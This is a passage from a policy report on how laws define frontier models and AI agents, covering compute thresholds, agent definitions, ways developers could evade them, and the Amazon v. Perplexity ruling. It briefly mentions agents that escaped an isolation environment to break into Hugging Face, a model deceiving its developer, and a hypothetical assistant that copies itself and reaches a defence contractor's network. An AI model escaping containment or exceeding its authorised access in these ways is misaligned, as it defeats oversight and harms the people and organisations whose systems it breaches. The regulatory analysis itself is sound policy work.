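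Even so, the wording made enforcement harder than necessary. If the law had covered every tool that scores applicants, an inspector could have determined whether it applied by looking at the software and how the firm had connected it to its hiring process. Under the city's rules, the inspector must also work out how much the score influenced people's decisions.

An AI agent would make that reconstruction even harder. It could read applications, interview candidates by chat and write a page of prose about each one. A lawyer might argue that the page is not a "simplified output" and that the manager who read it exercised judgement.

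The EU's draft guidelines would rule out most of this argument for European employers, because human involvement would not change the purpose of a hiring system. The Act's exemption for preparatory tasks would not usually help them either, because it excludes systems that profile people, and software that ranks job applicants by their personal characteristics normally profiles them.

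## Training compute thresholds for frontier models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A threshold on training compute applies whatever the model is for, unlike the EU's high-risk tier. The EU and California now attach duties to general-purpose models above a fixed number of operations, and New York will do so from January 2027. Lawmakers call the models they are targeting "frontier models", meaning the most advanced of their time.

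### Why lawmakers use compute

Training compute is a technology-based measure that a company can estimate before training a model. Developers have to reserve chips months ahead, so they know roughly how large a training run will be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell companies to estimate the figure before the main run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if it will cross the EU's threshold. Companies cannot test a model's abilities that early because the model does not exist yet.

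California's threshold of 10^26 operations also excludes almost all ordinary software. Simple thermostats and invoice scripts aren't trained. According to the Commission, training a language model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) typically takes about 10^23 operations. California's threshold is a thousand times higher. Under the Commission's guidelines, the number of operations is the number of chips multiplied by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second, half of them used), 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for almost four months. A bill analysis from the California Legislature quotes supporters who said that companies above this threshold spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

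Compute thresholds were partly meant to pick out a few rich companies. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff, compares the EU's compute threshold to the 45 million monthly users that make a website a "very large online platform" under another EU law. Outsiders can detect large training runs to some degree, because few firms make the chips. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that companies do not necessarily disclose the exact compute they use, or even track it.

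### The EU, California, New York and the federal draft

The EU's AI Act uses compute as evidence of something else. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and a model enters that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the wording reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations. (Floating-point operations are sums on numbers with a decimal point.)

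A company can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but not by arguing that its safety measures have removed the risk. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if it judges the model to be as capable or influential as those above it. The EU's definition is therefore based on capability in principle, with the compute threshold as a shortcut.

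California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has no presumption to rebut. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a "foundation model" trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data.)

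New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended definition of a frontier model, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's word for word. The amendment also removed a $100 million training-cost test and a clause on models distilled from larger ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Removing the distillation clause affects how easily developers can evade the law.

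The discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later training in much the same way. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put their names to it in June 2026.

| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
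| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | General-purpose model; the company can rebut the presumption | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Foundation model; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 | No duties up to $50 million in revenue; heaviest duties above $500 million | Discussion draft |

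The revenue conditions make a large difference to young companies. A laboratory with billions from investors and no sales could train a model above the compute threshold and have no duties under the federal draft's definition. In California, the same laboratory would have to publish basic facts about the model at release and report serious incidents, but would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

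### A worked example

For a common type of language model, the European Commission gives an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. The computer uses about two of these operations to make a prediction and about four to correct the parameters afterwards.

Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

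6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25

The model's training compute is almost five times the EU's threshold and a little under half of California's. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission but would have no obligations under California's SB 53. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, a model of the same size would need more than 83 trillion training tokens, or another 5.2 × 10^25 operations of later training.

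The threshold is less precise than the formula suggests. The Commission accepts any estimate that the company honestly believes is accurate to within 30%, so a company could report 9 × 10^24, just below the EU's line, for a model whose true figure was 1.1 × 10^25. A company must count the computing used to generate private synthetic data (training examples written by a model), including examples it discards. It can leave out computing used for safety tests, failed experiments, and generating synthetic data that anyone can download.

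The Chinese company DeepSeek has trained a highly capable model with less compute than either threshold. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and for this kind of design only the active parameters count in the formula. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming tests.

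A fixed compute threshold also catches more models every year as chips get cheaper. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Without an update, the threshold will cover many models that are far from the frontier while still missing efficient ones like R1.

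### The same model in a chat window and in an agent

The model in the worked example has the same compute figure, 4.8 × 10^25, whether it is used through a chat window or runs for a week in a scaffold with a command line and a memory. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that an agent's abilities come from the scaffold "as much as the model", and finds that none of the main threshold regimes imposes any duty based on computation at run time.

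Adding up the operations an agent uses while it works would not help much, because even a long and dangerous run would be negligible next to training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. An agent that produces ten million tokens over several days uses about 4 × 10^18 operations, roughly one twelve-millionth of the training figure.

The American drafters clearly had agents in mind, since SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal draft all define "catastrophic risk" to include a model that carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight", or that evades the control of its developer or user. But these definitions only determine what a company has to assess once its model exceeds the compute threshold, and don't bring smaller models under the law.

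The California and New York laws also leave out some incidents with larger models, because they count loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so a company in OpenAI's position would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a much higher catastrophic risk. The federal draft drops the injury condition. It also requires a new public report when a company releases a frontier model with a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how the model is deployed, such as a new feature. Adding an agent mode to a chatbot could well qualify. This is the closest any of the four texts comes to addressing the scaffold, though it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

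### Adding ability without crossing the line

#### Distillation

Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a company uses 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher model with a trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The teacher then writes a trillion tokens of private training text, which takes about 2 × 10^24 operations. A student with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The student's total is 3.8 × 10^24, well under both thresholds, because the Commission's guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

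A model trained on a stronger model's outputs will not match that model at everything, but it may be far more capable than its own training compute suggests. DeepSeek used this method on a small scale in 2025, when it taught reasoning to much smaller models from Alibaba and Meta with about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model.

The guidelines may partly close this gap for a company that distils its own model. They treat anything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next. On that reading, the student model would share its teacher's classification, though a student trained by a different company would be a new model. New York's original law had a clause for such cases, and Cooley's account of the amendment suggests that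 legislators dropped it to bring the text closer to California's.

#### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

Later training takes little compute compared with the first run, so a developer can usually add skills to a model without changing the total much. It is harder to decide how the threshold applies when a second company does the later training. California defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. This seems to leave out a small firm that downloads somebody else's frontier model and spends a few thousand dollars improving its hacking ability.

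Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes legally responsible as the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The test is relative because the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat people who modify small models differently from people who modify large ones.

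For the model in the worked example, a third of the original training compute is 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Another company could therefore use 1.5 × 10^25 operations to modify the model, more than it takes to train a systemic-risk model from scratch, and still not become its provider under the rule. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Knowing the figure or being able to estimate it thus lets the company do almost five times as much retraining.

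The European Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third mark and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". The mark is only an indicative criterion for whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a regulator could still pursue a small but dangerous modification. But the company making it would have little warning, which removes the main advantage of a numerical threshold.

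#### More computation at run time

A model can also do better if it uses more computation when answering. Developers let it reason at length before it answers, or they generate many answers and select the best. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the reduction surely varies between tasks.

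*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that performance eventually levels off as run-time compute increases, so a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But laboratories have quickly been finding ways to use more run-time compute before performance levels off, and the paper concludes that this "threatens to break" the whole approach of training-compute thresholds.

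There are two proposed fixes. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models that have had extra training to benefit from long reasoning. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a score that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and run-time compute. The score is probably a better guide to ability, but a developer could not calculate it before release, since customers decide later how long the model runs. A developer could apply the lower threshold before release, and it would be easier to put in a statute. But most new models now have this extra training, so in practice the second threshold might simply lower the limit from 10^26 to 10^24.

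### Chips designed around a threshold

Nobody has yet documented an AI company shrinking a model to stay under a compute threshold, but chip makers have modified chips to stay under the limits in export rules. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded a certain processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It included the data-exchange condition because a large model has to be trained on thousands of chips working together.

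Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did calculations just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it followed with the H800, a similar version of the more powerful H100. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The A800 and H800 were legal because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia therefore had to change only one specification, and it chose the one that mattered less to many buyers.

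The Commerce Department rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the data-transfer condition and restricted chips by their total processing performance. It also added a limit on performance per unit of chip area, so that a company could not get around the rule by selling several small chips in place of a large one. The rule now covered the A800 and H800. In December the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI work, she would control it the next day.

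Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score on the new performance measure was 2,368, and the relevant limit was 2,400. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at calculation but had faster memory, which matters most for running a model after training. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, citing the chip's memory and data-transfer speeds. (Three months later the government said it would grant licences after all.)

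This case is good evidence that companies will design products to fit a numerical threshold when enough money depends on it, but weaker evidence that they would do so under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Nvidia stood to lose most of its sales in a large market, whereas a laboratory that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations mainly has to write and publish documents, follow its own plan and report incidents. Few companies would weaken their best model to avoid those duties. If a law required a licence above that threshold, or banned training above it, the incentive to stay below it would be much closer to Nvidia's.

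Regulators also differ in their ability to respond. The Commerce Department could change its own rule, but still took a year to do so. In the EU, the Commission can amend the compute threshold. An earlier version of California's bill let the attorney general adjust its definitions, but legislators removed that power in response to opposition, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Instead, a state department will review the definitions every year from 2027 and send recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could verify that.

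### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these criticisms, but reply that compute was meant as a cheap way to select the few models that should undergo expensive tests, not as a measure of danger. Ansari agrees that thresholds are "a useful pre-screen" but argues that they cannot govern what happens after training. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and ability, and uses it because it has found nothing better that companies can easily check.

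The reply works well against the charge of over-inclusion, because later tests can show that a model caught by the threshold is harmless. In the EU, a company can also have its model removed from the class by proving that it is not among the most advanced. The reply works less well against under-inclusion, because nobody has to test a model that falls below the threshold. A first filter should therefore be low, with an easy exemption for models that turn out to be safe. The EU's rule roughly does this. The American texts set the threshold ten times higher and offer no exemption, which makes sense for limiting the burden to a few large companies but not for finding every dangerous model.

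California's SB 53 includes a finding that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may then need another law. The statute encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents with models below its compute threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but someone must first recognize that the model is dangerous.

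### The six systems under the compute thresholds

In the table, the chatbot and both coding agents run on the model from the worked example, with 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

| System | EU systemic-risk tier | California and New York | Should be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| Scheduled script that emails overdue invoices | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | No | No | No |
| Chatbot without tools | Yes | No | No |
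| Coding agent that works for hours with tools and no approvals | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same coding agent in disguise | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these laws cover the chess engine, however much compute its makers use, because they all require generality too. The Commission gives the example of a model that was trained with 10^24 operations, above its 10^23 guideline for general-purpose models, but can only play chess. The definition of an AI system is less clear about the engine, because the result depends on whether the engine learned to play.

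The last three systems use the same model, so moving the compute threshold can't separate the chatbot from the agent. If training the model had taken 2.4 × 10^26 operations, all three systems would be covered everywhere. If it had taken 3 × 10^24, none of them would be covered unless the Commission designated the model.

Neither disguise affects whether the model meets a compute threshold, because neither changes how the model was trained. To avoid the threshold, the operator would have to replace the model itself, for instance with a distilled one. That takes more effort than a disguise but may be unnecessary, since these duties fall on the company that developed the model. A business that gives the agent its tools, its permissions and a week without supervision has no duties under any of the four thresholds unless it also trained the model or, in the EU, substantially retrained it.

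## Laws and guidance that define AI agents by name

A law that defines the agent itself could reach the business that runs it as well as the model's developer. American contract law has contained such a definition since 1999, and governments and regulators have written several more in the past two years.

### The "electronic agent" of 1999

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for American states, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999. The act defines an "electronic agent" as "a computer program or an electronic or other ..." used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Every state except New York has adopted the act, and Congress put nearly the same definition into a federal statute in 2000.

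This definition does not require goals, planning or learning. It covers the checkout page of any online shop. It also covers a script that emails overdue invoices, because the script is a program, it initiates an action, and nobody reads the emails before they go out.

The drafters needed that breadth because, without it, a buyer or seller could argue that an order software accepted overnight was not a contract, since no human at the shop had agreed to it. Under the Act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents had done or reviewed the terms.

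Covering so much software does little harm, because the Act puts almost no burden on the owner. Someone who runs an invoice script doesn't have to register it, test it or report its mistakes. The Act's main effect is that a deal made through the software can bind its owner, which the owner usually wants. A thermostat arguably fits the definition too, but the Act has no effect on it because it makes no contracts. The same definition would be far too broad if Congress required a licence for every "electronic agent".

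A company would also gain nothing by evading the definition. If it made an employee click "approve" on every order, its software might fall outside the definition, but the employee's click would bind the company under ordinary contract law.

In their official comment, the drafters of the 1999 definition treat an electronic agent as a tool that works within its preset programming. They add that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. Language-model agents now act this way, which makes the contract rule harder to apply to them. An invoice script sends only the invoices its owner set up, but an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York", an example from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, may choose a room that costs far more than its user expected. The agent clearly meets the definition, but it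 is less clear that the user should have to pay.

### Two bills in Congress

#### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. The bill would let people use software of their choice to shop, post or manage accounts for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. It would also impose duties on that software and its providers, including loyalty to the user and keeping real-time records of the software's actions.

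*AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft published by Senator Warner's office, defines a "custodial user agent" as "a software-based agent that is expressly authorized by a user" to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The draft does not define "software-based agent", and its definition of a custodial user agent does not mention autonomy, goals or planning, or require AI. So a ten-line script that reorders coffee every month could qualify if its owner authorised it properly.

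A one-page summary from Senator Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act*, instead describes an AI agent as something that senses its surroundings and makes decisions towards a set goal with little human oversight. It may act "autonomously or according to preestablished rules or objectives". Because of the word "or", this description covers an ordinary thermostat, which senses the temperature and follows a preset rule to turn on the heating with nobody watching. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives a third description, in which the bill covers programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools autonomously. The draft's definition contains none of those elements. Neither description would have legal force, but a company that relied on either could badly misjudge whether the bill applied to it.

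The draft also makes good conduct part of the definition. If a user gives an agent vague, undocumented permission, the agent is not a "custodial user agent" and the duty of loyalty doesn't apply to it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons warned of the same mistake when they argued for keeping meaningful human control out of the definition of those weapons. The mistake does less harm here because providers have a reason to meet the definition. Platforms don't have to admit an agent unless its provider has registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

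That reason no longer holds if an agent can reach the platform another way. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft bill does not address agents that control a user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. The bill also counts a person who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider, so the owner of the coffee script would have to register with the FTC before using the official interface, although the agency could allow self-attestation.

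#### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. The bill directs the standards agency NIST to write standards for finding, identifying and controlling AI agents on an organisation's network. Common Dreams describes the standards as voluntary, but Gottheimer's office, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), says federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents.

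Under the standards, an organisation would keep a continuous inventory of "every AI agent operating on their systems", verify who built and operates each one, and be able to cut off its access at any time. Gottheimer's announcement does not define "agent". The omission matters little for voluntary advice, but a contractor required to list every agent needs to know whether its invoice script counts as one.

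Both bills will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes them first.

### Official descriptions of agentic AI

Regulators and government agencies have written fuller descriptions in guidance. The table compares five recent wordings with UETA's. One is from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and the last two are from New Zealand's business ministry and the Australian state of New South Wales.

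| Wording | Independence from people | Goal | Planning | Tools or outside access | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UETA | "without review or action by an individual" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Law in 49 states |
| AI AGENT Act, discussion draft | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Must deal with a large platform | Draft of a pending bill |
| AI AGENT Act, one-page summary | "minimal human oversight" | "a defined goal" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
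| EDPS | No step-by-step instruction | Complex and overarching | Yes | Yes | Description only |
| New Zealand | "autonomously" | Tasks for a user or another system | "designing its workflow" | "available tools" | Guidance |
| New South Wales | "little or no human input" | "a goal" | Yes | Yes | Guidance |

Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It describes agentic systems as systems that can plan across several steps to achieve a set objective, which is close to what a legal definition of dangerous agents would need to cover. But the framework is voluntary, and the OECD's February 2026 paper on agentic AI is not binding either.

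Only UETA's wording is law, and of the others only the AI AGENT Act's could become law. These are also the two that leave out goals and planning. Their drafters had little need for either, because a contract can be binding and a platform can give software access whether or not the software plans. The more detailed descriptions come from officials who were explaining a technology and did not have to decide whom to fine.

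### Osmond and Jego's survey

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven frameworks with the technical documentation of six companies that build agents, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. They concluded that none of the frameworks describes agents accurately, and sorted the errors into four categories: treating software as a human mind, confusing agents with groups of agents, treating autonomy as a matter of degree, and mistaking stored text for learning.

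The EU AI Act is the only binding legislation in the survey, and it doesn't define agents. The OECD and G7 principles, NIST's risk framework and Singapore's general AI framework of 2020 don't define them either. One entry is an academic working paper and another is a press release from the Bank of Singapore. The survey is therefore better evidence of how officials and companies describe agents than of how laws classify them.

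#### Human vocabulary

New South Wales describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". Osmond and Jego object that a language model only predicts the next piece of text. In their view, words like "decide" lead regulators to govern a machine's supposed judgement and overlook the permissions a developer gave it.

Osmond and Jego are right that permissions are much easier to inspect than judgement. But a law can say that a system plans without claiming that it has a mind, as Chan and colleagues do with the words "as if". Osmond and Jego also go too far when they write that an agent's instructions and tools strictly limit what it does. An instruction in a prompt does not restrain an agent the way a missing password does. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also had to escape an environment meant to isolate them first. Even if that environment was badly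 built, a less capable agent would probably have stayed inside it.

#### One agent or several

Osmond and Jego report that the EDPS distinguishes a simple "AI agent" from "agentic AI", a term it reserves for a system that coordinates several communicating agents. A European Commission report on the European market also calls agentic AI "a multi-agent system".

This is the survey's strongest criticism. A single model that can run code and write to a live database can do serious damage on its own, while several models that only exchange messages may affect nothing outside their conversation. If a law used the EDPS's category, a company could avoid the law by giving the whole job to one agent.

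#### Learning and memory

The New South Wales guidance says that an agent "adapts continuously through learning". According to Osmond and Jego, most agents do not, because the numbers inside the model stay fixed after release. Instead, the scaffold saves notes from earlier work and later adds them to the model's input.

A definition that required learning could therefore exclude nearly every agent on the market, if a court accepted this technical meaning of the word. Osmond and Jego also warn against making companies re-certify an agent because it has supposedly evolved, when "in reality the system has not changed at all". This warning is less convincing. An agent with six months of saved notes may behave very differently from the one the company tested, even though the model is identical, so someone worried about its behaviour has good reason to test it again.

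### Architecture or degree

The remaining criticism concerns the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which appears in the EU AI Act and in NIST's framework. Osmond and Jego call this a fallacy. In their account, a chatbot does not become an agent by gradually losing human supervision. It becomes one when a developer puts the model in a loop:

1. The scaffold prompts the model to produce text.
2. It reads that text as a command.
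3. It carries out the command using an outside tool.
4. It adds the result to the model's input and starts again, until it reaches a stopping condition.

This test helps drafters because an inspector can read the code to see whether the loop exists. It also separates a chatbot without tools from a coding agent built on the same model, which neither the EU's definition of an AI system nor a compute threshold can do. Osmond and Jego point out that a huge model used only to write text has no agency, while an older, smaller model in a loop with access to a database is "highly agentic".

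Chan and colleagues hold the opposing view, that agency comes in degrees. A loop that runs twice and reads a calendar has the same structure as one that runs for a week with permission to change a bank's software, so the structure cannot explain why only the second is alarming. The two differ in the number of steps, the tools, the permissions and the model's skill, all of which vary by degree.

Osmond and Jego themselves describe agency in degrees. They call some systems "highly agentic" and say others have "very limited real-world agency". They also complain that a definition aimed at "Level 4 or 5" systems would create a safe harbour for "Level 3" agents, which is an argument about where to draw a line on a scale.

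The two views concern different properties of a system. One is whether a model's output can trigger actions without a person in between. This is mostly a yes-or-no matter, and a drafter could use it to exclude ordinary chatbots. The other is how much harm the system could then do, which is a matter of degree. A law based only on the first property would also cover low-risk systems, such as an assistant that checks the weather and adds a reminder to bring an umbrella.

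An operator could also evade the loop test by paying someone to click "approve" without reading. Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's text and the execution of a command. The paid approver restores that step, so on their account the coding agent would lack autonomy altogether.

Their proposed definition describes an agentic system as one that pursues defined goals by planning and carrying out multi-step actions "with minimal human intervention", while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". "Minimal" is again a matter of degree. Read literally, the requirement to operate within guardrails would exclude an agent as soon as it broke out of them, which is when a regulator would most want the law to apply.

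### The problem of the unit

Even a good description of an agent leaves open what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. A man's AI assistant offers to speed up his home internet, and he accepts. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult a network-mapping service and agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that approved the connection.

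The original assistant and its copies could count as eighteen agents, because each has its own task and memory, or as one, because they started out identical and worked for the same person. Legislators can choose among at least four units for counting agents.

| What counts as one agent | Who would normally have the duties | How a company could avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | Build the agent on a model the law doesn't cover |
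| The model with its scaffold | Whoever puts the two together | Sell them separately and let customers connect them |
| One running copy | Whoever starts it | Divide the work among many copies |
| A group of copies | Whoever coordinates them | Spread the copies across several firms, or give them separate goals |

Suppose a law applies to any agent that can spend more than $10,000 without approval. A company runs 100 copies of an agent and gives each a limit of $9,000. The law covers none of them if it treats each copy as a separate agent, but it covers them all if it treats the group as one agent, because together they can spend $900,000.

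Time limits are even more awkward, because ten copies of an agent working at once for four hours each do forty hours of work in an afternoon. A law aimed at agents that work for more than eight hours would have to specify whether the limit applies to the copies' combined hours or to the elapsed time.

Counting a group of agents as one agent closes these gaps but requires a rule for which agents belong to a group. If all the agents that one company operates form a group, a bank with 5,000 unrelated customer-service assistants has a single agent. If agents form a group only when they share a goal, the company can avoid grouping by describing each copy's goal narrowly. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems take the second approach and group agents by the purpose of their linked actions.

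What a law counts as one agent also affects penalties. If a regulator suspends an "agent" after an accident and the law counts each model as one agent, every customer of that model loses service. If the law instead counts each running copy, the suspended copy may have stopped running months earlier. The inventory in the Stop Rogue AI Act raises a similar problem. A list of the agents in the Hugging Face incident could reasonably have had about 1,200 entries, two (one for each model), or one.

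Warner's draft would bar a custodial user agent from passing its authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" without the user's specific permission. It is unclear whether "operated by another entity" applies to the word "agent". If it does, a provider can make as many copies of its own agent as it likes without asking the user. If it doesn't, the agent may need new permission each time it starts a helper.

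#### Tracing agents to people

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with consistent goals. They think law will need both, because agents will increasingly act without human review, and a penalty can deter only if it falls on the right agent.

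Many duties can be enforced without counting agents, as long as someone can trace each action to an operator. For example, a rule could require whoever operates an agent to keep logs and carry insurance. Counting is necessary if a rule sets a limit per agent.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a kind of corporation that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold money and computing power, and each of its official actions would need a digital certificate. A regulator could then count corporations instead of the AI copies inside them. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents in charge to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since otherwise they could lose the corporation's resources. This would avoid the problem of deciding what counts as one agent, but it relies on a prediction about how future agents will behave. They also think voluntary adoption would not be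 enough. A law that made A-corps compulsory would have to specify which systems need one, so its drafters would again have to define an agent.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, American judges had to separate an AI agent into its parts. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

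Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and obtained a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It treated the assistant, "however advanced", as a tool. Because the user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed the site.

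This is close to the view of UETA's drafters, who also treated software as a tool of its user. But the result depended on where the parts of the system ran. If Perplexity's own servers had contacted Amazon, the outcome might have been the opposite, even with the same model and instructions. A company can therefore change its legal position by moving one connection to the customer's laptop, without making the agent any safer.

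The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win this claim. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, and they left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

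The reasoning works well for a shopper who asks for a product and gets help finding it, but less well for an agent that goes somewhere its user never intended. In the story by Arbel and colleagues, the user did not intentionally access the defence contractor's network, the software is not a person, and the developer's servers may never have contacted that network, so nobody may have violated the statute. The Ninth Circuit did not have to consider such a case, and Ropes & Gray expects the analysis may change as agents act with less direction from users.

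### The six systems under two definitions

The table applies UETA's definition and the EDPS's category of "agentic AI" to the six test systems.

| System | "Electronic agent" under UETA | "Agentic AI" as the EDPS uses it | Should be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Arguably | No | No |
| Scheduled script that emails overdue invoices | Yes | No | No |
| Chess engine | Arguably | No | No |
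| Chatbot without tools | Yes | No | No |
| Coding agent that works for hours with tools and no approvals | Yes | Only if it coordinates other agents | Yes |
| The same coding agent in disguise | Yes if it splits its runs, doubtful if someone approves each step | Only if it coordinates other agents | Yes |

UETA's definition covers almost everything because it depends on the absence of human review, which is normal for software. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the definition covers the coding agent when an employee approves each step. A court could hold that an employee who clicks without reading has not done a "review", which might keep the agent covered. But the definition also excludes software if an individual takes "action", and a click is an action.

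The EDPS's wording correctly excludes all four harmless systems. It covers systems with complex goals, planning and tools, which a thermostat and an invoice script clearly lack. Approval clicks would probably not exclude the coding agent, because a person who approves a step has not given step-by-step instructions. The wording's weakness is that it requires several agents. Without that requirement, it would classify all six cases correctly, though a court would still have to decide how complex a goal must be and how much planning is enough.

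## Proposals to restrict long-term planning agents and superintelligence

Most of the definitions discussed so far determine who must register, test or report. Two recent proposals would instead use definitions to ban building some AI systems. Mistakes in a definition matter more in a ban, because an over-inclusive definition makes ordinary products illegal. One proposal, by five researchers, defines the banned systems by how developers design them, while the other, a US Senate bill, defines them mainly by what they can do.

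### Long-term planning agents

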